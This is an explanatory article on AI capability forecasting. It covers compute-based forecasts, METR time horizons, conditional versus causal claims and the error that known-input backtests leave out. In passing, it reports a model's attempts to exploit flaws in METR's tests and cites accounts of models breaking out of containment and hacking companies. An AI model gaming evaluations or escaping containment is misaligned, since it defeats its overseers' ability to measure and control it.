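# Evaluating AI capability forecasts that assume known future inputs such as compute

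## How AI capability forecasts use compute and other inputs

An AI capability forecast is an estimate of what AI systems will be able to do at a later date, or once their developers have put a certain amount of resources into them. Companies and governments use these forecasts to judge how soon safety measures have to be ready and how much warning they will have before a system becomes dangerous. The quantity being forecast may be a test score, the length of the software tasks a system can finish, or the share of the economy's work that machines could take over.

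Most quantitative forecasts of this kind have two steps. The forecaster first predicts an input, which may be the amount of compute developers will use for training, the amount of money they will invest, or just a model's release date. The forecaster then maps that input to a capability, using a relation fitted to past models. If x is the input and g is the relation, the forecast is g(x̂), where x̂ is the predicted value of x.

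Many forecasters put nearly all their effort into g, and either borrow x̂ from someone else's projection or stipulate it. The assumed input of a forecast is the quantity the forecaster takes as given, and the realised input is the value that quantity later turns out to have. The response curve is the relation g over every value x might take.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, used this structure in *GATE* (2025), a simulation of AI's effects on the economy. The first module converts a path of investment, in dollars, into computing resources for AI. The second converts those resources into the fraction of economic tasks that AI can automate, and the third converts automation into output, part of which the simulated economy reinvests in AI. Users choose the parameters, and the simulation calculates the results. Investment in GATE therefore depends partly on the outcome,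 since an economy in which AI pays off sooner also spends more on it.

### Training compute and algorithmic progress

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb for language models is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on one trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Forecasters usually count compute in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

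Compute became the usual input because performance has tended to improve regularly with its logarithm. Whitfill and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, whose main purpose is to project what slower growth in compute would do, checked this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. These are two families of models whose makers trained several sizes with nearly the same methods. The fitted relation was

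log h = constant + β log C

where C is training compute and h is the length of task that a model can handle. The line did not fit perfectly, but it was reasonably accurate over about four orders of magnitude.

Other researchers go from compute to a test score through an intermediate quantity. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) first fits, for each of 17 test tasks, the curve

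B(C) = E + A (C / 10¹⁸)^(−α)

B is higher when the model assigns less probability to the correct answers, so lower is better. E is the part of B that remains however much compute is used, and α sets how fast the rest shrinks as compute grows. With α = 0.1, for instance, ten times the compute leaves 79% of the rest. An S-shaped curve then turns B into accuracy. The researchers left one model out of every fit and used the fitted curves to predict its accuracy from its compute, 1.225 × 10²¹ FLOP. They predicted 0.3837, and the model scored 0.3865. This is impressively close, but the researchers knew the model's compute exactly, so they tested g and not x̂.

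Such chains can also amplify small errors. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tries a similar two-stage method as a baseline, with bits-per-byte (a measure of how well a model predicts text) as the intermediate quantity. The target model, at 10²³ FLOP, was near the steepest point of the S-curve, where a small error in bits-per-byte causes a large error in predicted accuracy.

The relation between compute and capability also changes over time. As researchers find better architectures and training methods, the same compute yields more capability, which is called algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) considers two ways of measuring it: the fall over time in the compute needed for a given capability, and the rise over time in the capability that a given amount of compute yields. Forecasters often combine compute and algorithmic progress into a single number, effective compute,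 which is training compute multiplied by an estimate of how much more efficient algorithms have become. If algorithms now need a third of the compute they needed two years ago, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP today counts as 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute relative to two years ago. GATE uses effective compute, though Epoch AI concedes that this measure reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and misses improvements that work better at some scales than at others.

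Compute is only one input among several. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that anyone who forecasts a future model's capabilities assumes they are tracking every factor that will change, including architecture, data quality and training set-up. They want regulators to make developers state and defend such assumptions. That would help outsiders a lot, since they often lack even the compute figure for leading models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) reports that 19 of 27 closed systems in its sample lack a training compute estimate, including every closed release from 2026.

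Many forecasters therefore use the release date instead, as a stand-in for compute, algorithms and other inputs. A trend over dates continues only as long as these inputs keep growing together much as they did before.

### Benchmarks and METR's time horizon

Forecasters usually measure capability with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark becomes less useful once models solve nearly all its tasks, because the score can barely rise any further. Scores on an old benchmark and its replacement are hard to compare.

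Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed the time horizon as a common scale. Most of them work at METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. They assembled 170 tasks, largely in software, and timed skilled people on most of them. They then ran AI agents on the same tasks and fitted, for each agent,

p = σ(β (log h − log t))

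Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The fit gives h and β. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. With natural logarithms and β = 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon has a two-thirds chance of success on a one-hour task and one-third on a four-hour task. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

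Measured time horizons have risen steeply. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few that could establish an upper limit. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. Cheating also makes measurement harder. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated the model's attempts to exploit flaws in the tests.

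METR published its newest measurements on 20 November 2026 in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, while models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement. For forecasters, the growth rate is more reliable than the estimate for any single model. In a note on the limits of the time-horizon measure, METR put the usual error for a single model at about a factor of two in each direction, which has little effect on a slope fitted over several orders of magnitude.

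Time horizons also depend heavily on whose time is used to measure task length. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems. Companies' internal figures look much less dramatic than METR's, perhaps partly for this reason. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* puts its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks at 46% in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such in-house data with horizons that others infer from a general capability index by assuming that the horizon doubles about every five points. He finds that the inferred horizons at 80% success are 33 times too long for OpenAI's work. The choice of reference worker could explain much of that gap, though probably not all of it.

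### How forecasters state and score predictions

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to outcomes, for example "a 70% chance that some model passes a 40-hour horizon by the end of 2027". For a quantity, forecasters often give a prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. Coverage is the share of these intervals that contain the actual outcome.

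*Meta Models* (2026) gives an example from a training run by Marin, an open project that builds language models. On 25 August 2026, the researchers froze a forecast of the run's loss (its prediction error, where lower is better) based on compute, model size and progress through training. Their 90% intervals contained all 14 of the values that followed. But these values are successive readings from a single run, so they amount to far fewer than 14 separate tests. Intervals that were too wide would also have contained every value.

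Probability forecasts are calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts informative, because someone who always gives the long-run average can be calibrated without showing which events are more likely than others.

Root mean square error is a common measure of accuracy for single-number forecasts. It is the square root of the average squared miss, so misses of 3 and 4 points give about 3.5. Interpreting the figure requires a baseline for comparison. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) predicts how AI agents score late in a long task from their scores earlier on. Its best method has an average error of 2.31 points, compared with 3.10 for repeating the last early score, so modelling reduces the error by 0.79 points.

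A proper scoring rule scores probabilistic forecasts so that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. The standard example is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 from forecasting 70% and a worse 0.30 from forecasting 100%.

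Finally, a backtest fits a forecasting method on earlier data and scores it on later data that already exists. For example, it might fit the method on models released up to 2023 and predict those released in 2024. Pimpale and co-authors tested forecasts of AI benchmarks this way. Backtests give quick answers where a real forecast would take years to resolve, but the person running one can look up inputs that nobody knew at the time.

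### Three forecasts with an assumed input

Kwa and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the time horizon on release date. They found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240, and extrapolated to a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Getting from there to 167 hours takes 6.5 doublings, or 3.7 years, which leads to the end of 2028. Since o3 was above the trend line, the line reaches that horizon later. The only explicit input is the date, which is known in advance, but the extrapolation also assumes that spending, chips and algorithms will keep contributing to progress as they did from 2019 to 2025.

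In the Marin forecast, the researchers also predicted a loss of 2.031 at the end of training, with an interval from 1.850 to 2.455. This assumed that the run would finish. It crashed with less than 15% of the training done, so the end-of-run prediction remains untested.

The assumed input can also be political. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in November 2026 that, assuming "we do nothing to slow down", he would be surprised, though not shocked, if AI came nowhere near fully automating AI research by the end of 2028. He adds that the timelines become longer if laboratories or governments limit the pace.

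A capability forecast can be correct even when its assumptions about compute are wrong, because the errors can cancel out. Suppose a forecaster expects compute to grow a hundredfold and each tenfold increase to multiply the time horizon by 4, for a total factor of 16. If compute grows only tenfold but that increase multiplies the horizon by 16, the forecast is exactly right, although the forecaster overestimated compute growth and underestimated its effect.

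A failed forecast is no easier to interpret than a successful one. Extending the 207-day trend from o3 to February 2026 gives a time horizon of about five hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and five hours was at the very bottom of its confidence interval. METR had changed its task suite by then, but that is unlikely to explain much of the gap, since METR (2026) re-estimated 14 earlier models on the new suite and most values stayed within their old confidence intervals. So either the measurement is noisy or progress has sped up. If progress has sped up, developers may have spent more than the trend implied, or they may have gained more capability from what they spent.

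Researchers disagree about whether faster growth in inputs explains the recent speed-up in AI progress at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies on internal data, and Anthropic redacted most of the key parts. According to the summary in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), progress there is now about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in compute is not the cause and attributes roughly 80% of the speed-up, very uncertainly, to the use of AI in the research itself. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. On either account, a forecast that extended the old trend would have underestimated progress.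 Forecasters would need to project inputs better if Imas and Garicano are right, or revise the response curve that relates inputs to progress if METR is right.

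## Conditional forecasts, unconditional forecasts and claims about cause

A sentence that links compute to capability can express several different claims. Let X be an input, such as the compute used in the largest training run by 2030. Let Y be an outcome, such as AI systems being able to finish a month-long human software project by 2030.

- The unconditional forecast, P(Y), is the probability of Y allowing for every value that X might take.
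- The conditional forecast, P(Y | X = x), is the probability of Y among the futures in which X turns out to be x.
- The causal claim, which statisticians write P(Y | do(X = x)), is the probability Y would have if someone set X to x from outside, whatever value it would otherwise have taken.

An unconditional forecast is an average of conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely each input is:

P(Y) = Σ P(Y | X = x) P(X = x)

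Suppose a forecaster thinks the largest run will use 10²⁷ FLOP (30% likely), 10²⁸ FLOP (50%) or 10²⁹ FLOP (20%), and gives Y a probability of 30%, 60% and 90% in those cases. Then P(Y) is 0.09 + 0.30 + 0.18, or 57%. The 90% applies only if the largest run uses 10²⁹ FLOP, which the forecaster considers unlikely. Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, make the same distinction for epidemic models: a forecast accounts for all future values of x and their likelihood, while a scenario projection takes one value as given.

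People easily confuse conditional forecasts with causal claims because English uses "if" for both. A forecast of Y given that X is high matches the effect of making X high only when nothing else drives both X and Y. If something does, learning that X is high is also evidence about that common cause, so it changes the forecast of Y by more or less than the effect of X itself.

### Why compute depends on capabilities

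Compute fails this test. When a company's models work well, customers pay more for them, investors expect more from the next ones, and the company buys more chips. Capability in 2027 therefore affects compute in 2029. It also affects capability in 2029 directly, since developers build on methods that already work. So earlier capability is a common cause of later compute and later capability.

Epoch AI's *GATE* contains this loop. In an optional part of the simulation, investors start out unsure how much work a given amount of compute will automate, and revise their beliefs as results come in. Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to reduce investment. In such an economy, heavy spending tends to follow good news about AI, so anyone who sees heavy spending should also raise their estimate of what each unit of compute achieves.

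A small model shows how large the difference can be. Let U stand for how well current AI methods work, and V for everything else that affects compute, such as chip supply and interest rates. Both are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Compute and capability, on some suitable scale, are

X = U + V
Y = X + U

Good methods raise capability here both directly and by attracting money for compute. The slope of the line that best predicts Y from X is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. Since Y = 2U + V, the covariance is 2 + 1 = 3. The variance of X is 2, so the slope is 1.5. When observed compute is one unit higher, the line predicts 1.5 more units of capability.

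Adding a unit of compute from outside leaves U unchanged, so Y rises by exactly 1. The other 0.5 in the prediction arises because a forecaster who learns that X is one unit higher infers that U is probably half a unit higher too.

The claims also differ in how much uncertainty they leave. For X = 2, the model gives:

| Claim | Mean of Y | Standard deviation of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional forecast (X unknown) | 0 | 2.24 |
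| Conditional forecast (X observed to be 2) | 3 | 0.71 |
| Causal claim (X set to 2) | 2 | 1.00 |

Someone who reads the conditional forecast as a causal claim therefore overestimates the effect of compute and is too confident in that estimate. Setting X gives no information about U, so it doesn't narrow down U the way observing X does.

The size of this mistake depends on why compute varies. In general, the slope is 1 + Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(V)). If chip shortages and interest rates affected compute far more than the success of AI did, so that V had a variance of 9, the slope would be 1.1 and the mistake would be minor.

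A conditional forecast can also understate the causal effect of compute. Better algorithms might make a very large run unnecessary, so a high X would be a sign that algorithms had improved less than expected. With X = V − U and Y = X + U, observing one more unit of compute predicts only 0.5 more units of capability, though adding a unit still causes an increase of 1. For AI in the 2020s, the revenue effect is probably the stronger of the two, but nobody can determine its size from a chart of compute against capability.

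### "Given 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030" and "given a licensing law"

A forecaster who gives Y a 90% chance "given 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030" has usually imagined how a training run that large came about. The run would be extremely expensive, so developers probably earned a lot of money from earlier models. Presumably no war cut off the supply of chips, and no government stopped the project. These conditions are evidence about capability in addition to the compute. A government considering paying for the run can't assume that its money would give Y a 90% chance, because a subsidy would supply the compute without the commercial success that normally comes first.

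Training experiments come closer to supporting the causal claim. The lines that Whitfill and colleagues fitted through the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families mostly reflect differences in compute that developers set deliberately, whereas a trend through the leading models of successive years can also reflect other changes over that time. But the experiments hold methods fixed, so their results apply to a narrower question than the government's. Extra compute across the industry would also allow more research experiments, which would improve the methods.

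With laws, confounding (the distortion that a common cause produces) can even reverse the apparent direction of an effect. Suppose a licensing law halves the chance of an AI catastrophe whatever else happens, and that legislators mostly pass it after a serious incident, which is also a sign that the technology is dangerous. These made-up numbers describe such a case:

| Situation | Chance that the law passes | Catastrophe with the law | Catastrophe without it |
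|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident (20% likely) | 80% | 5% | 10% |
| No serious incident (80% likely) | 10% | 0.5% | 1% |

The chance of catastrophe is 3.5% among futures with the law and 1.5% among those without it. The law appears to more than double the risk because two-thirds of the futures with it contain a serious incident, compared with about one in twenty of the others. Imposing the law regardless of incidents would make the risk 1.4%, and blocking it regardless would make the risk 2.8%. An insurer who knows only that the law has passed should use 3.5%, but a legislator who wants to know what the law does should compare 1.4% with 2.8%.

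The current American debate could easily produce this pattern. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), from a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, covers the arguments over regulation alongside reports of models that broke out of containment during tests and hacked real companies. It also says the president prefers voluntary screening of new models to an industry-wide mandate. If the United States adopts strict licensing in the next few years, it may well do so after an alarming incident.

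People who study prediction markets have argued about this problem for years. In a conditional market, traders bet on an outcome given some condition, and the organisers cancel the bets if the condition is not met. The economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, a system in which a society would choose policies by comparing prices in these markets. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* objects that the prices estimate non-causal probabilities, and constructs an example based on the 2016 US presidential election in which a futarchy makes the wrong decision as a result. The blogger Dynomight makes the same objection in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* and compares the prices to correlations in observational data.

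Hanson replies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that prices conditional on random decisions solve the problem. If a lottery settled a small share of decisions, and traders bet on the outcomes in those cases, incidents could no longer influence both the decision and the outcome. The argument is sound, and the same logic makes training experiments informative. But it's hard to imagine a legislature deciding by lottery whether to license AI developers, so for national laws the objection stands in practice.

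### Conditions in published forecasts

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers of 1,714 respondents gave it a 50% chance by 2047. Respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

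So the 2047 forecast is conditional. A world war would presumably violate the condition. It's less clear whether a ban on large training runs would, since most of science would continue as before.

The same survey also asked 774 respondents a similar question without the condition: when could machines do every occupation better and more cheaply than people? The 50% date was 2116, almost 70 years later than for the question with the condition. In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) mentioned that respondents might conceivably have expected a major disruption to science. The journal version still lists the missing condition as a difference between the questions, but omits this explanation.

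Disruption is unlikely to account for the whole gap. The respondents gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037 and 50% by 2116, and a straight line between these points gives about 15% by 2047. If both questions describe the same event, and a disruption would rule it out before 2047, then this 15% equals the 50% chance given no disruption times the chance of no disruption. The chance of no disruption would then be 30%, so respondents would have had to consider a major disruption 70% likely within 24 years. Grace and colleagues also point out that the occupation question came after a series of questions about particular jobs, and the wording may have led people to picture something harder.

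Grace and colleagues keep the condition in their abstract, but people who quote them often drop it. The trade publication PYMNTS ran the headline *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, also omits the condition when its summary lists the 2047 median beside prediction markets and compute-based models that point to the 2030s. The survey's next round, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, moved the date to 2042. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports the new date in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The article defines high-level machine intelligence but gives no condition, although the survey question presumably still included one.

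If a forecast is quoted without its condition, readers can't tell that it excludes the risk of disruption, so they can't adjust for that risk. Someone who sees a 20% chance of a disruption that would prevent high-level machine intelligence by 2047 would lower the probability of reaching it by then from 50% to 40%. Readers also can't reliably compare forecasts. A prediction market that allows for war and a survey that excludes it could produce different dates even if all participants held the same beliefs.

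The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters, makes its date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) conditional on the event happening this century, rather than on an input such as compute. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median forecast for the date is 2050, with a 25% chance that it happens by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. FRI's definition of AGI requires a commercial system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks and at no more than five times the cost.

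This condition concerns the outcome itself and has nothing to do with compute or any other input. It simply removes the futures in which AGI arrives after 2100 or never. Readers can undo it, because FRI published the 80% as well:

| Year | Probability if the panel agrees before 2100 | Unconditional probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The unconditional median is therefore later than 2050, at around 2057 if the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. This is approximate because multiplying two medians doesn't give exactly what the median expert would have answered. Readers may skip this conversion because FRI's own heading refers to "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". AI Impacts doesn't report a probability of disruption alongside its date, so readers have to supply their own.

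People can also add a condition to a forecast when they quote it. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, told TVW that the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey sees about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". According to Portfolio, the question was about the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. That outcome is broader than killing everyone, and the question didn't include the condition that development continues. If respondents saw, say, a 25% chance that people stop in time, and no risk in that case, an unconditional 10% would correspond to about 13% if building continues.

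*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how little is known about the effect of such wording. For an event at Harvard, the organisers adapted the AI Impacts question and added the condition that AI development continues unimpeded. Before the event, the audience's average answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The added condition is one possible reason for the difference, but so are the self-selected audience, the use of answer ranges and the two years of progress between the surveys, and nobody has separated their effects.

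Other forecasts take a policy as given. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025, once under business as usual and once in a scenario with "pragmatic mitigations". Under business as usual, they gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With mitigations, only five remained above 10%. The difference shows the causal effect of the mitigations only if the experts imagined the same world both times except for the policy. An expert who assumed that governments would act only after a disaster would have imagined a more dangerous world for the second rating. Neither set of ratings gives an unconditional risk, which would also require the probability of each policy.

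Forecasts are also often conditional on effort. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives timelines conditional on AI development "going as fast as is technically feasible". When Grace and colleagues asked about 39 specific tasks, they counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could build a system for it within a year "if they chose to", and told respondents to ignore whether any laboratory would. This is close to a causal claim, because it concerns what would happen if a laboratory were made to choose the task. Laboratories tend to choose tasks that look easy, so their success rate on the tasks they attempt would overstate feasibility.

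Grace and colleagues also asked a purely causal question in the 2023 survey. Respondents estimated how much slower AI would have progressed if only half as much of each of five inputs had been available over the past decade. They thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it least. But so many answered exactly 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspected some had misunderstood the question. Experts may find questions about cause much harder than questions about dates.

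Some forecasts state no condition. In the FRI survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 some model would have an eight-hour time horizon at 80% success. The median among superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, was 2028. FRI didn't tell either group to assume anything about compute, wars or laws, so their forecasts should allow for all three.

### Who needs a conditional forecast

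Sarma and colleagues argue that officials have made little use of forecasts partly because forecasts don't show how decisions affect outcomes. An official who learns that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a particular policy would change that chance. They want forecasters to ask how timelines would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. They also compare AI forecasts to military planning, where planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

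This argument is good for causal claims but much weaker for conditional forecasts, though the two are worded identically. An official who subsidises compute in the model above gets 1 unit of capability for each unit of compute, so a forecaster who reports 1.5 has misled them. A forecast is useful to someone who controls an input only if it states what happens when they change it.

Hardly anyone controls the whole input either. A company chooses its own training runs but not its rivals', and a government can restrict chip exports without deciding how much its own companies invest or how many chips other countries make. Such a decision-maker should set the part they control and average over the rest. For a policy a that influences compute,

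P(Y | do(a)) = Σ P(Y | do(a), X = x) P(X = x | do(a))

Suppose a subsidy raises the chance of a 10²⁹ run from 20% to 40% and lowers the chance that the largest run stays at 10²⁷ from 30% to 10%. If the forecaster's conditional probabilities of 30%, 60% and 90% still applied, P(Y) would rise from 57% to 69%. But those conditional probabilities partly reflect the commercial success that usually comes before a large run, so the subsidy would probably raise P(Y) by less than 12 points. Even this official needs probabilities for compute as well as the conditional forecast.

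Most readers of AI forecasts, such as insurers, universities and small software companies, have no control over compute, laws or the other inputs. Conditional forecasts can still help them update quickly when news about compute or a new law arrives. They can also plan for several scenarios, but a small organisation can't prepare for all of them and needs some idea of which are likely. A university deciding this year whether to redesign a degree can't do much with "90% given 10²⁹ FLOP" until it knows how likely 10²⁹ FLOP is. In the example above the chance was one in five, and the university should plan on 57%.

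## How knowing the inputs shrinks the measured error

Researchers usually estimate the likely error of an unconditional forecast with a backtest, in which they can look up how much compute developers really used. Testing a forecast as if the forecaster had known its inputs exactly from the start is called idealised conditioning. It leaves out the error from predicting those inputs, but that error remains when someone uses the method to forecast the future.

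Economists distinguish two kinds of accuracy. Ex ante accuracy is how well a model forecasts using only the information available at the time, including forecasts of the inputs. Ex post accuracy is how well the same model forecasts when given the actual inputs. A model with one input is enough to show what determines the gap between the two.

### The error with and without the input

Let the outcome be

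Y = a + bX + e

Here Y might be the logarithm of the time horizon and X the logarithm of training compute. The term e, which averages zero, covers everything else that affects Y. We assume for now that the forecaster knows a and b exactly.

With the realised input in hand, the forecast is a + bX. It misses by e, so its mean squared error (the average squared miss) is Var(e). In a real forecast, the forecaster has to use a prediction X̂ instead, and the miss is

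Y − (a + bX̂) = b(X − X̂) + e

The first part is the input error, which arises because the realised input differed from the assumed one. The second is the model error, which would remain even if X̂ had been right. Squaring the miss and averaging gives

ex ante mean squared error = Var(e) + b² × MSE(X̂) + 2b × Cov(X − X̂, e)

where MSE(X̂) is the mean squared error of the input forecast. A test with known inputs measures only Var(e). If the covariance is zero, the ex ante error is larger by b² times the mean squared error of the input forecast. The slope b matters a lot here. The more a model makes capability depend on compute, the more its accuracy suffers when compute is uncertain, and a test with known compute hides exactly that.

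A hypothetical example shows the size of the effect. Compute and time horizon are both measured in factors of ten (log10 units), and b = 1, so ten times the compute gives ten times the time horizon. The model error has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the compute forecast error has a standard deviation of 0.3, or a factor of two. Both errors are normally distributed with mean zero and are independent of each other.

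When compute is known, a 90% interval extends 1.645 × 0.2 = 0.33 log10 units in each direction, or a factor of 2.1. Having to forecast compute as well raises the standard deviation to √(0.04 + 0.09) = 0.36 and widens the interval to a factor of 3.9. For a central forecast of 40 hours, the first interval runs from 19 to 85 hours and the second from 10 to 157.

Trouble starts when someone takes the interval from the known-compute test and attaches it to a real forecast. An interval of 0.33 is only 0.91 of the true standard deviation, so it covers about 64% of outcomes. More than one outcome in three falls outside an interval that should miss one in ten. The mismatch depends on how well people can forecast compute:

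| Standard deviation of the compute forecast's misses | Correct 90% interval | Outcomes within a factor of 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (compute known) | factor of 2.1 | 90% |
| 0.1 (factor of 1.3) | factor of 2.3 | 86% |
| 0.3 (factor of 2) | factor of 3.9 | 64% |
| 0.6 (factor of 4) | factor of 11 | 40% |

Forecasts of compute are usually less accurate further into the future. An error estimate that assumes compute is known may therefore be nearly right for a capability forecast one year ahead but far too small for one ten years ahead.

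The example sets the covariance to zero, but for compute it could have either sign. In the previous section's small model, compute was U + V, where U stood for how well current AI methods work and V for things like chip supply. The slope of capability on compute was 1.5, and the mean squared error with compute known is 0.5. A forecaster who predicts V perfectly but misses U entirely has an ex ante error of 0.5 + 2.25 + 1.5 = 4.25. One who predicts U perfectly but misses V entirely has an ex ante error of 0.5 + 2.25 − 1.5 = 1.25, even though both forecasters miss compute by the same typical amount.

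The error in forecasting compute and the error in predicting capability from compute can add up or partly cancel, depending on why compute exceeded its forecast. If methods work better than expected, each unit of compute also achieves more, so the errors add up. If the cause is a larger supply of chips, the errors partly cancel, because a slope of 1.5 overstates what extra chips achieve alone. Surprises about AI revenue are probably more common than surprises about chip supply, in which case assuming zero covariance between the errors is too optimistic.

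### Uncertain coefficients

In practice, forecasters have to estimate a and b from a limited number of past models. In *The Error of Forecast in Econometric Models when the Forecast-Period Exogenous Variables*, Feldstein (1971) gave formulae for the standard error of a forecast when the future inputs are uncertain, for single equations and for systems of equations, and discussed the problem of defining forecast intervals in that case.

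The calculation for one input is short. Let x be the distance of the realised input from its average in the past data, v the variance of the estimated slope, and v₀ the variance of the estimated line's height at that average. Let s² be the mean squared error of an input forecast that is right on average and whose misses are independent of the estimates. Then

ex post mean squared error = Var(e) + v₀ + vx²

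ex ante mean squared error = Var(e) + v₀ + vx² + (b² + v)s²

Uncertainty about the slope appears in two terms. The term vx² grows with the square of the distance from past data and affects both figures. The other term, vs², multiplies the slope uncertainty by the uncertainty about the input and affects only the ex ante figure.

If the slope in the earlier example has a standard error of 0.1 and compute is 100 times its past average (x = 2), uncertainty in the slope adds 0.04 to both errors, as much as the whole model error. This leaves out v₀. The product term adds only 0.0009. The 90% intervals become factors of 2.9 and 4.8, and the narrower interval would cover 74% of real outcomes. Coverage rises from 64% only because extrapolation has made both forecasts less accurate. A researcher who estimates the error from how well the line fits old data, without testing it on later models, also leaves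 out vx².

Even if the slope estimate and the input forecast both have normal errors, their product doesn't, so multiplying its standard error by 1.645 gives only an approximate 90% interval. *Consistent forecast intervals when the forecast-period exogenous variables are stochastic* (1996) proposes a bootstrap instead, which derives the interval from many resampled versions of the data. In simulations, these intervals came close to their stated coverage.

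With the numbers above, the departure from normality would be tiny. It matters more when there are few past models to fit, because v is then large. A forecaster unwilling to assume any distribution could use Chebyshev's inequality, which guarantees 90% coverage for an interval of 3.16 standard deviations each way if the variance is right. In the first example that would be a factor of 14, which is too wide to be much use.

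### When leaving the input out is better

If an input is hard enough to forecast, a model may do better without it. Ashley (1983), in *On the usefulness of macroeconomic forecasts as inputs to forecasting models*, found a simple criterion for this. A forecaster who ignores X can still predict that Y will be at its average, which is a + bμ, where μ is the average of X. This forecast misses by b(X − μ) + e. With the covariance at zero, the two options have these mean squared errors:

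using X̂: Var(e) + b² × MSE(X̂)

ignoring X: Var(e) + b² × Var(X)

Including the input therefore makes the forecast worse whenever MSE(X̂) > Var(X). This condition doesn't depend on b or Var(e), so a bad enough forecast of compute will make the capability forecast worse even if compute and capability are strongly related and a researcher has measured that relation well.

Always predicting the average of X gives a mean squared error equal to X's variance, and an input forecast fails only if its error is larger than that. Ashley tested macroeconomic forecasts from a variety of sources and found that, with a few notable exceptions, those made more than a quarter or two ahead commonly failed. He concluded that either the forecasts were no better than the historical average, or forecasters should not put them directly into a model as if they were the true values.

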